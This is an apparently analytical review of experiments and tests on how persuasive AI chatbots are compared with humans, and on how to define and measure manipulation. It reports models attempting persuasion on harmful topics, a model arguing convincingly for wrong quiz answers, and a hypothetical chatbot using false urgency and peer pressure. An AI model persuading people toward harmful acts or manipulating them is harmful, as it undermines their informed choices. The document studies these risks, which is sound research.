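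A few people could be much more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated each person's persuasive effect. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9 in the first two experiments. This method moves estimates based on few conversations towards the group's average, and the debaters had only about 18 conversations each, so it could underestimate someone exceptional. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

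AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who already mostly agreed (3.7 points at the 75th). It was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Making AI write like a debater

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close this gap by changing the conditions for both the debaters and the AI.

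Researchers invited 43 debaters back and gave them a tool for studying the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the tool may not have made them more persuasive.

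The researchers also created a constrained AI, which waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day with this formula:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations, its new target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. The method matches the average length over the whole experiment, but individual messages can be much longer or shorter.

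The constraint cut the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) says the researchers helped the humans and handicapped the AI until the two sides drew level. This is fair, because the tie took coaching as well as the constraint. Subtracting 4.2 points from the AI's usual effect leaves it about a point ahead of the debaters before coaching. If the two experiments are comparable, the constraint therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the AI's 6.0-point lead in the first.

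Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter that people can equal AI only if researchers put "artificial constraints" on it (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*). Such constraints can still reveal why AI persuades better. The chat window also constrained the human persuaders. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the persuaders couldn't start typing until the other person had replied, so they had to write every message from scratch while someone waited.

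The debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, or 34 words per minute, just over a quarter of the speed of a fast typist copying a manuscript. At Zheng and Meister's one bit per character, that is about 2.8 bits per second, well below the supposed limit of 10 bits per second on human behaviour. The debaters presumably spent most of the time reading the other person's reply and deciding what to say. Speaking at 160 words per minute, they could have delivered about 250 words in the same time, nearly as many as the AI wrote.

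### How many facts fit into a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think writing faster helps a persuader because it makes room for more facts. They used software like that in the *Science* experiments to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12.

If facts explain the difference, the constraint should mostly have affected how informative people found the AI. Participants' ratings fit this. Ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. Participants rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human, but this evidently didn't make up for the reduced content.

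Claim density also predicts how persuasive each group is. A linear model using the logarithm of the number of claims accounts for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect between conditions (R² = 0.89). Once the researchers allowed for the number of claims, the difference between people and the unconstrained AI was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The R² of 0.89 describes averages for a small number of groups, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The human persuaders form only four groups: ordinary people, tournament winners, and the debaters before and after coaching. These groups differ in skill, practice and motivation as well as in how many facts they use. A skilled debater may use more facts and also be better at choosing which objection to answer, and the correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

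Accurate claims alone predict persuasion less well than all claims together, with an R² of 0.75. If people were responding to the truth of what they read, accurate claims should predict persuasion at least as well. This suggests that false claims can also persuade somewhat, at least when readers have no time to check them. The evidence is limited because the models varied widely in accuracy, with some more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

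The constrained AI's results also fit the theory poorly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that coached debaters made roughly 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. When the researchers added it to their comparison, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. The long waits may have made the AI less persuasive, or claims may persuade less when a 55-word message leaves no room to explain them.

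Shorter messages contain more claims for their length. Over six messages, the constrained AI made about 3.6 claims per 100 words, compared with 2.1 for the unconstrained AI. The same thing happened in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment in which people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI. A version instructed to be concise wrote 52 per cent fewer words than the standard one but made only about a third fewer claims. Another version, instructed to avoid facts, wrote 829 words per conversation but made only 7.1 claims. An experimenter can therefore change length and claim density by different amounts.

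### Five hundred times the speed

On the figures from the first experiment, the AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debaters:

(294 words ÷ 1 second) ÷ (54 words ÷ 95 seconds) ≈ 517

This may overstate the difference, because the delay of less than a second may be the wait for only the first words of a reply. If so, at 100 tokens per second, a 294-word reply takes nearly four seconds, and the ratio falls to about 140. Either way, the AI's persuasive effect was only 1.4 times that of the coached debaters and 1.7 times that of the same group before coaching.

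Much of the AI's speed is wasted because the other person still has to read the message. Zheng and Meister put reading speed at 28 to 45 characters per second. At five characters per word, the AI's 294 words take 33 to 53 seconds to read. A debater's 54 words take 6 to 10 seconds to read, after a 95-second wait. Including waiting and reading time, the AI gets words to the reader 11 to 16 times as fast as a debater does. The table shows how the AI's advantage shrinks from writing the message to changing the reader's opinion. The middle three rows are estimates from the averages above.

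| Measure | AI's figure as a multiple of the debaters' |
|---|---|
| Words written per second | over 500 |
| Words read per second of waiting and reading | 11 to 16 |
| Words in a conversation of six replies | 5.4 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 8 to 12 |
| Persuasive effect | 1.4 to 1.7 |

As the logarithmic relationship predicts, a tenfold increase in the number of claims is associated with less than double the persuasive effect. The tenth statistic about pensions presumably persuades less than the first.

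Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* attributes AI's advantage to how much it knows and how fast it can present that knowledge, and argues that AI will probably become more persuasive because both keep improving. The argument about speed fails in a live text conversation. If a faster chip cut the AI's delay from one second to a tenth of a second, someone who needs half a minute to read the reply wouldn't notice. Longer messages could carry more facts, but doubling their length would raise the reading time for six replies from 3–5 minutes to 7–10, and many people would start to skim.

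The argument that AI persuades better because of what it knows is stronger than the argument about speed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the *Science* experiments, on 60 of the same political stances, but with a newer model. The newer model made 2.01 factual claims per message, compared with 0.70 across the conditions of the earlier work. The researchers think the change of model is the most obvious explanation, though they didn't compare the two models under controlled conditions. A model that knows more relevant facts, or chooses them better, could be more persuasive without writing faster.

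### Length or delay?

The constrained AI wrote shorter messages than the ordinary one and also made people wait longer for them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Separating the two would take two further conditions, one in which the AI sends 55 words immediately and one in which it sends 294 words after 92 seconds. Message length would be responsible, and speed would have no effect of its own, if the short, immediate messages did as badly as the short, delayed ones, or if the long, delayed messages did as well as the ordinary AI's.

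There is some reason to expect that length matters more than speed. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply should make a conversation less enjoyable, yet enjoyment fell by only about half as much as the ratings for argument strength and learning. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) also found that longer messages were generally more persuasive, although the gains weren't consistent and excessive length might bring in irrelevant material. But that study tested language models persuading other language models, so its results may not apply to people, who can get bored by long messages.

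Instructing a model to write 55 words also changes what it writes. It has to drop examples, skip qualifications and choose one argument where it would otherwise have made three, so the instruction does more than slow down the same message. At the debaters' rate, the AI's usual 294 words would take more than eight and a half minutes to write, and a conversation of six replies would last most of an hour. A persuader in a live chat therefore needs to write fast to write at length. A person with a stock of prepared paragraphs could send long replies without typing them, so letting debaters paste in their own research would be a simple way to test whether the AI's advantage comes from typing speed.

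These results provide little evidence about the effect of operations per second. The models lost about 30 per cent of their persuasive effect because they were told to be brief and their replies were delayed, while their parameters, training compute and available hardware stayed the same. The ratio of a chip's FLOP/s to an estimate for the brain would therefore have been the same before and after. A chip does need enough computing power to write 294 words while a person waits, but a model that already writes ten times as fast as people read gains nothing from more speed within a single conversation.

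### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK's team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

In the November version of their results, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The June figures were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. The AI was about three times as effective in both versions, but that ratio is very imprecise. The June interval for the canvassers runs from zero to 12.8 pence, so they may have raised almost nothing or nearly as much as the AI. In June, they also found that the AI increased the share of people who donated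 by 6.0 percentage points and the amount donors gave by 12.9 pence.

It isn't clear that writing rate explains this result. The experiment didn't include an AI limited to short, slow messages, so nobody knows whether the AI's lead would have survived that limit. The claim-density explanation may not apply to donations either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), five of the same researchers found that the more people felt they had learned, the more their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.85), but how much they felt they had learned didn't predict whether they acted (−0.16). Conversations full of information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at getting people to act.

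The researchers gave the fundraising AI a different prompt, which told it to explain what a donation would achieve. Participants rated it above the canvassers on that and on six other techniques the prompt hadn't mentioned. The largest gap was in helping people form a concrete plan to give, and the next largest was in leading them from a small commitment to a bigger one. This looks more like skill at fundraising than the effect of supplying many facts, though a faster writer can also fit more techniques into one conversation.

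Linch objects that the study overstates this result, because people may treat fractions of a pound quite differently from ordinary donations. The money was also a bonus that participants had just received for taking part. A doorstep canvasser usually asks for a regular payment from someone's own bank account, which gives the person much more reason to resist.

### Ten months later

The follow-up survey in September 2026 typically came ten months after the conversation in the first two experiments and five months after it in the third. By then the AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen to 1.9 points, 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects also faded substantially. If the debaters' effect of 8.3 points shrank in the same proportion as the AI's, it would have fallen to 1.2 points, and the AI's lead would have fallen from 4.6 points to 0.7.

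People from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and it tested only the effect of one conversation, or of a few on different subjects. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might hear the same case many times, and no one has measured whether the effect then lasts or builds up.

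The experiments involved strangers exchanging text, and Hackenburg and colleagues say AI may have no such advantage over someone the audience already knows and trusts. A friend who rarely cites statistics can still be persuasive. Talking face to face would also remove the limit of typing speed, but people might not be much more persuasive that way. Earlier studies found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and that attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

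Secrecy may also have helped the AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive. Participants in the expert-human study didn't know whether they were talking to a machine, but that alone may not matter much, since another study found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, because its visible influence on the world seems so much smaller than one would expect from the experiments. Linch's rating and the experimental results can both be right, because Linch also counts mass persuasion, relationship-building and deception as persuasion, which is a much broader ability than the experiments measured. But weak visible influence is hard to interpret, since successful persuasion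 by AI may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also sees getting people's attention, rather than persuading them, as the main obstacle. Outside paid experiments, AI's writing rate matters mainly because one system can hold many conversations at once, while a canvasser can hold only one. This lowers the cost of each conversation, but people still have to be willing to take part. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

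## Which tests measure persuasion directly?

A direct test of persuasion measures how much a message or conversation changes what people believe or do. Counting a persuader's claims with software, or asking readers how convincing a message sounds, doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. An experiment can show this if it has real participants, random assignment and a control group. It also needs human persuaders to compare AI's persuasiveness with people's, and a behavioural outcome and a later follow-up to test whether AI's influence matters outside the experiment.

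### What each requirement is for

The people being persuaded have to be real because a language model playing a person may not react as a person would. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference between them afterwards comes from the persuader. The groups can still become different if more people drop out of one than another. In two of the experiments that compared AI with debaters, people were more likely to drop out if their persuader was human. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated AI's lead under the assumption about dropouts that was least favourable to AI, and AI was still more persuasive.

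A control group shows what would have happened without the persuasion. For example, some people would sign a petition without any encouragement. Comparing AI with human persuaders shows whether its effect is large or small by ordinary standards, but only if the humans try hard. Crowd workers paid a flat fee may not, which could make AI look more persuasive than it is.

The behavioural outcome matters because people can change their answers without changing what they do. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) borrow a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues between an opinion, which is someone's usual answer to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. They think the most dangerous effects of persuasion often come from changes in attitudes, because attitudes are closer to actions. By this definition, the 0–100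 ratings in most AI experiments measure opinions, although researchers usually call them attitudes.

A follow-up shows whether the effect lasts. It also helps rule out that people were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for months. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's small remaining effect was statistically detectable, but the human persuaders' effect of 0.4 points was not.

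The fundraising experiment in the same study meets all six requirements, but people only decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. A test can therefore meet every requirement and still leave out the most important decisions.

### A quiz with money at stake

The first experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

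Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Software randomly assigned 180 quiz takers to work alone, 354 to chat with a human persuader and 354 to chat with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, it randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

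| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers, about twice as much as the human persuaders did. Overall, quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 per cent of the time and the answer a person argued for 59.9 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the persuader would still choose the persuader's answer about half the time, because the software randomly chose which answer the persuader argued for. Measured from that 50 per cent baseline, Claude's influence was 17.5 points and the human persuaders' was 9.9.

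The study's two measures don't fully agree. Each question had only two possible answers, so when Claude argued for the right one, the share of people who followed it should equal the share who answered correctly. The reported figures are 88.6 per cent and 82.4 per cent. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, although Claude was ahead on both measures.

Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. To test whether length explained Claude's lead, Liu and colleagues multiplied the number of extra words it wrote over the whole quiz (622) by the gain in compliance associated with each word (just over 0.01 points). The result, about 6.5 points, is most of the lead. But the 95 per cent interval runs from just below zero to 12.2, so length may explain all of the lead or none of it.

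Confident language gave a clearer result. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words got higher compliance. This accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's lead. The explanation doesn't seem to apply generally, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. Neither team assigned writing styles at random, so the words may only accompany something else that persuades.

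Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, which leaves about four points by the tenth. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. When Claude argued against a right answer and quiz takers stayed at least 80 per cent confident in it, their compliance on later questions fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People apparently learned to distrust Claude when they caught it arguing for something false, which an experiment with a single conversation would not have shown.

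A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, but had no human persuaders. Liu and colleagues instead compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the two kinds of question used in both experiments. DeepSeek led by 3.2 points overall, which could be due to chance. It was significantly better than people only at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the researchers did not randomly assign quiz takers to DeepSeek or a person.

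The quiz measures actions with a financial cost, which most persuasion experiments don't. But few people have firm views about trivia. They may accept a stranger's answer to a factual question largely because they trust that the stranger knows more, and changing a political view usually takes more than that.

### Signing a petition

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* describes two UK experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, that measured both attitudes and actions. They included 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Software assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Participants then chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that either tried to get them to sign or discussed a neutral topic.

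To sign, people had to enter a name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second.

The first experiment also included actions that cost money or took effort. Participants gave the organisation an extra 4.9 per cent of their bonus, or about 8 pence. In another task, they could raise 3 pence for it with each click of a button, up to 100 clicks. Those who had talked to the persuasive AI made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group, and that difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out a petition about child poverty. AI's influence may therefore be weaker when an action takes more effort, though clicks and signatures are hard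 to compare.

The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, which combined five AI models with three kinds of conversation. Across these conditions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is significantly different from zero.

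These correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so the people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. They are also very imprecise, because they are based on only 8 or 15 conditions. The usual approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. Chance errors in each condition's estimate also tend to push a correlation towards zero.

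Comparing specific prompts gives better evidence. In the first experiment, a prompt telling the AI to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while prompts picked at random from a pool of 200 raised it by 0.07. Yet signatures rose by 12 points with the information prompt and 13 with the others. In the second experiment, the information prompt was one of the best at changing attitudes but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI choose among all the strategies raised them the most, by 23.7 points.

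The difference may arise partly because attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who had. A supporter may need only a reminder and a convenient moment to sign, and a rating of support wouldn't measure the change from agreeing to acting.

AI had a positive average effect on both attitudes and actions. Experiments on attitudes are still good evidence about attitudes, but they may not show which model or prompt is best at getting people to act. For example, the prompt asking for facts and evidence, which was the most persuasive in the *Science* experiments, might be a poor choice for a campaign that wants its supporters to vote.

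The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared their results with published studies of canvassing and direct messages, and found AI's effects similar or larger in many cases. Those studies used different petitions and different people, which makes the comparison much weaker than a direct test of AI against humans. The experiments also measured whether people signed straight after the conversation, which suits a petition but doesn't show whether they would take further action for the cause.

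### Judging written messages

A cheaper design has people read a single message. In Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues' *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), 4,955 Americans read messages by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants on vaccine mandates, election fraud and deportations. The researchers used a control group to measure each message's effect. GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by 2.4 when arguing against one.

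Almost all of this lead came from right-leaning messages, such as those claiming that US elections are rigged. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. GPT-4 may be better at one kind of argument, or the consultants who wrote the right-leaning messages may have been less persuasive. Any comparison with humans depends on which humans wrote the messages. The researchers also measured only what people thought after reading them.

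OpenAI's ChangeMyView test is less direct. It is named after a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The model writes a reply to a post, and human raters score how persuasive they find its reply and those of forum users. The result is how often the model's reply scores higher. A model at the 90th percentile outscores a randomly chosen human reply nine times out of ten, but the percentile doesn't show by how much, or whether either reply would change anyone's mind.

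The raters also aren't the people who posted the opinions, so they may overestimate or underestimate how well an argument would persuade someone who holds the view. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, add that such tests leave out tailoring an argument to the listener, which they consider crucial. In the *Science* experiments, personal details added less than half a point, so this omission may matter less than the failure to measure changes in opinion.

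### Tests in which one model persuades another

In two other OpenAI tests, a language model plays the person to be persuaded. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without the second model working out what the word is.

The money in MakeMePay is imaginary, so a model that pays loses nothing. It may pay because it goes along with whatever its partner proposes, whereas a person with real money at stake would be more careful. MakeMeSay measures skill at steering a conversation, which might be useful to a con artist, but someone who says a word like "garden" hasn't changed a belief or made a decision they would regret. Its score also needs a baseline, because a common word will come up unprompted in some conversations.

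In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for before it releases a model. OpenAI can therefore release a new model under the framework without reporting a score on ChangeMyView, MakeMePay or MakeMeSay.

Researchers also use simulated conversations to train models to persuade. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned records of people persuading each other into automated environments. They based the environments on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about influencing a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, made even small models significantly more persuasive in these environments.

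Such gains are hard to interpret. A model that practises against a simulation may learn arguments that would work on people, or it may learn quirks of the simulation, and only a test on people can show which. More practice gives the model more opportunity to find those quirks.

### Counting attempts

Researchers can't ethically use human participants to answer some of the most important questions about AI persuasion, such as how many people a model could persuade to join a terrorist group. Even on milder subjects, researchers drew severe criticism for testing AI persuasion on users of Reddit's ChangeMyView forum without telling them. Kowal and colleagues therefore designed the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds.

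APE has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and acts that almost everyone considers harmful. The test works in four steps:

1. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade a user of a statement.
2. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief in the statement of between 0 and 20 out of 100.
3. The two models exchange messages for three rounds.
4. One model checks each of the persuader's messages for a refusal, and another judges whether it is an attempt to persuade.

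A full run requires about 7,200 model responses (600 topics × 3 rounds × 4 roles) and takes around ten minutes through a commercial service.

Every model tried to persuade on every harmless topic, so the models differed only in the other categories. On the most harmful topics, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 cases out of 100. When the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts, it refused every time. OpenAI had evidently trained it to refuse to help with the acts, but this training didn't fully carry over to encouraging someone else to commit them.

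To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages that deliberately included difficult cases. The judge agreed with their majority view 84 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.66 implies that chance alone would produce about 53 per cent agreement. The judge did worse on the most harmful topics, with 77 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.55. The human labellers agreed with each other quite well on those topics (0.76 on a related measure), so the errors probably come more from the judge than from an unclear definition. Even so, when the researchers had five models judge the same conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on these topics stayed between 56 and 65 per cent.

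APE results have changed greatly between model generations. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives August 2025 results for four models, and even the most cautious attempted persuasion on about a quarter of the clearly harmful topics. FAR.AI shared its findings with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports far fewer attempts from a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and from the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

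In February 2026 Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported another round of tests. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never tried to persuade on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade. These results come from researchers outside the companies. Anyone can repeat the test because it is part of Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests for AI models. The Inspect Evals version still uses GPT-4o by default as both the simulated user and the judge, which makes results from different years easier to compare.

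APE gives the same score to weak and strong attempts at persuasion. The average effect of a request is roughly the attempt rate multiplied by the effect of each attempt. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model tries 30 per cent of the time and moves opinions by ten points when it does. Its average effect is three points. A second model that always tries but moves opinions by only two points has a smaller average effect, though APE would rate it as much more concerning. However, a determined user could repeat a request until the first model complied.

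The test also covers only models told to persuade. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a model pursuing its own goal might instead build a user's trust over many conversations. A low APE score shows that a model refuses open requests to persuade, but doesn't rule out this more gradual influence.

### Can a simulated persuadee replace a person?

A researcher could check simulated persuadees against people by testing the same persuaders on both. The simulation might only rank the persuaders correctly, or it might also get the size of each effect right. Suppose three models move people by 4, 5 and 6 points and simulated persuadees by 40, 50 and 60. The correlation is perfect and the simulation ranks the models correctly, but it overestimates each effect tenfold.

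*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* compares how well humans and OpenAI's o3 persuade a perfectly rational bot and real people. Humans were better at persuading the bot, but o3 was better at persuading real people, so the bot results gave the wrong ranking for persuading real people. However, the bot followed fixed rules, and a language model told to act like a particular person might be more realistic.

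Kowal and colleagues are also sceptical about language models. They report that earlier attempts to make AI judgements of persuasiveness match human ones had limited success, and that many researchers dispute whether language models can represent human thinking well enough. To test how finely a model can grade persuasion, they told GPT-4o to write messages at different strengths and had a judge guess the intended strength. The judge was right 86 per cent of the time with the simplest scale, but only 2 per cent with 100 levels, barely better than guessing. With 100 levels, the judge also chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. A simulated persuadee that reports its belief on a scale from 0 to 100 may have the same problem.

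The result can also depend on which model plays the person being persuaded. On APE's most harmful topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 64 per cent of first messages when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and in 71 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Its refusal rate fell from 28 to 19 per cent with the switch to Gemini. If the choice of simulated user affects whether a model attempts persuasion, it could easily affect whether the model appears to succeed.

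The best evidence for simulation is that the reward model in the *Science* experiments made open models more persuasive with real people by choosing their replies. A language model can therefore predict part of how people will react. But the reward model needed records of tens of thousands of real conversations, and it helped the companies' own models much less. It might also do worse on topics or persuaders unlike those in its training data.

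Simulated persuadees may be least reliable where human reactions depend on experience outside the text. They don't get bored by a long message, lose money they have earned or remember that a friend once fell for a similar story. Repeating the quiz by Liu and colleagues with simulated quiz takers would be a useful check of whether they, too, come to distrust a persuader that has argued for wrong answers. Until a simulation passes such checks, it is best used to choose which of many prompts or models to test on people.

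### The tests compared

The costs in the table are rough. The petition researchers paid about £12 an hour, so seven minutes of conversation cost £1.40 per person, or about £14,000 for the second experiment's 9,950 responses. The fundraising canvassers earned £140 an hour and held 1,020 conversations of about ten minutes, for a total cost of roughly £24,000. Neither figure includes time spent on questionnaires, waiting or preparation.

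| Test | Outcome measured | Human involvement | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising experiment (Hackenburg and colleagues) | donations, then and months later | persuaders and persuadees | about £24,000 for canvassers' conversations alone | only £1 at stake |
| Quiz (Liu and colleagues) | answers that affect earnings | persuaders and persuadees | pay and bonuses for 1,242 people | few people have firm views on trivia |
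| Petitions (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*) | signatures, donations and attitudes | persuadees | about £14,000 for one experiment's conversations | no human persuaders |
| GPT-4 against consultants | attitudes after one message | writers and readers | moderate, since many people can read each message | no conversation or action |
| ChangeMyView | ratings of persuasiveness | raters and forum users | moderate | nobody has to change their mind |
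| MakeMePay | imaginary payments | none | low | the payer loses nothing |
| MakeMeSay | saying a codeword | none | low | steering a conversation isn't persuasion |
| APE | attempts to persuade | a few people to check the judge | about ten minutes of computing | ignores whether attempts succeed |

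## Which tests measure manipulation?

A persuasion test measures how far people's opinions or actions shift. A manipulation test also has to identify how the persuader shifted them, and researchers disagree about which methods count as manipulation. The most thorough test so far is a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people, which measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's opinions or actions. When the researchers told the model to manipulate people in conversations about public policy, the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics more than tripled, but the model didn't change significantly more people's minds.

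### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who wants Tonya to do X instead of Y and has failed to convince her with reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common. Most philosophers define manipulation either as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Lawmakers tend to ask whether it harms the person's interests.

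| Definition | Clear example | Case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|
| Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning | a subliminal advertisement, if such things worked | a guilt trip, which the person notices and thinks about |
| Trickery that leads someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion | exaggerating a danger | nagging, which needn't mislead anyone |
| Pressure that falls short of force | threatening to end a friendship | a lie told in a friendly way |
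| Influence that harms the person's interests | talking someone into a bad investment | tricking someone into giving up smoking |

If "bypassing reason" means that reasoning plays no part at all, almost nothing counts as manipulation, not even Irving's tactics. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers deception and many uses of cognitive bias. But it leaves out nagging and peer pressure, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people can hardly fail to notice.

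*Interpersonal Manipulation* criticises the trickery account of manipulation but calls it the most influential. On this account, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken. A guilt trip is manipulative if the person using it thinks the guilt is undeserved. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's version as influencer-centred because it depends on what the manipulator intends. That makes it hard to apply to language models, since researchers disagree about whether a model intends anything. Most tests therefore look only at what a model writes.

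Suppose Maria rates her willingness to invest in a fund at 80 out of 100. A chatbot points out that the fund's 2 per cent annual fee would leave her with about 45 per cent less after 30 years than she would have without it. She checks the calculation and lowers her rating to 10. The chatbot has not manipulated her, even though the 70-point change is several times the average effect in any of the persuasion experiments.

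Suppose a different chatbot tries to sell Maria the fund by falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight and that every responsible parent she knows has already invested. She isn't persuaded and her rating doesn't change, but the chatbot still tried to manipulate her with trickery and pressure. A test that measured only her rating would miss this attempt and wrongly flag the honest chatbot.

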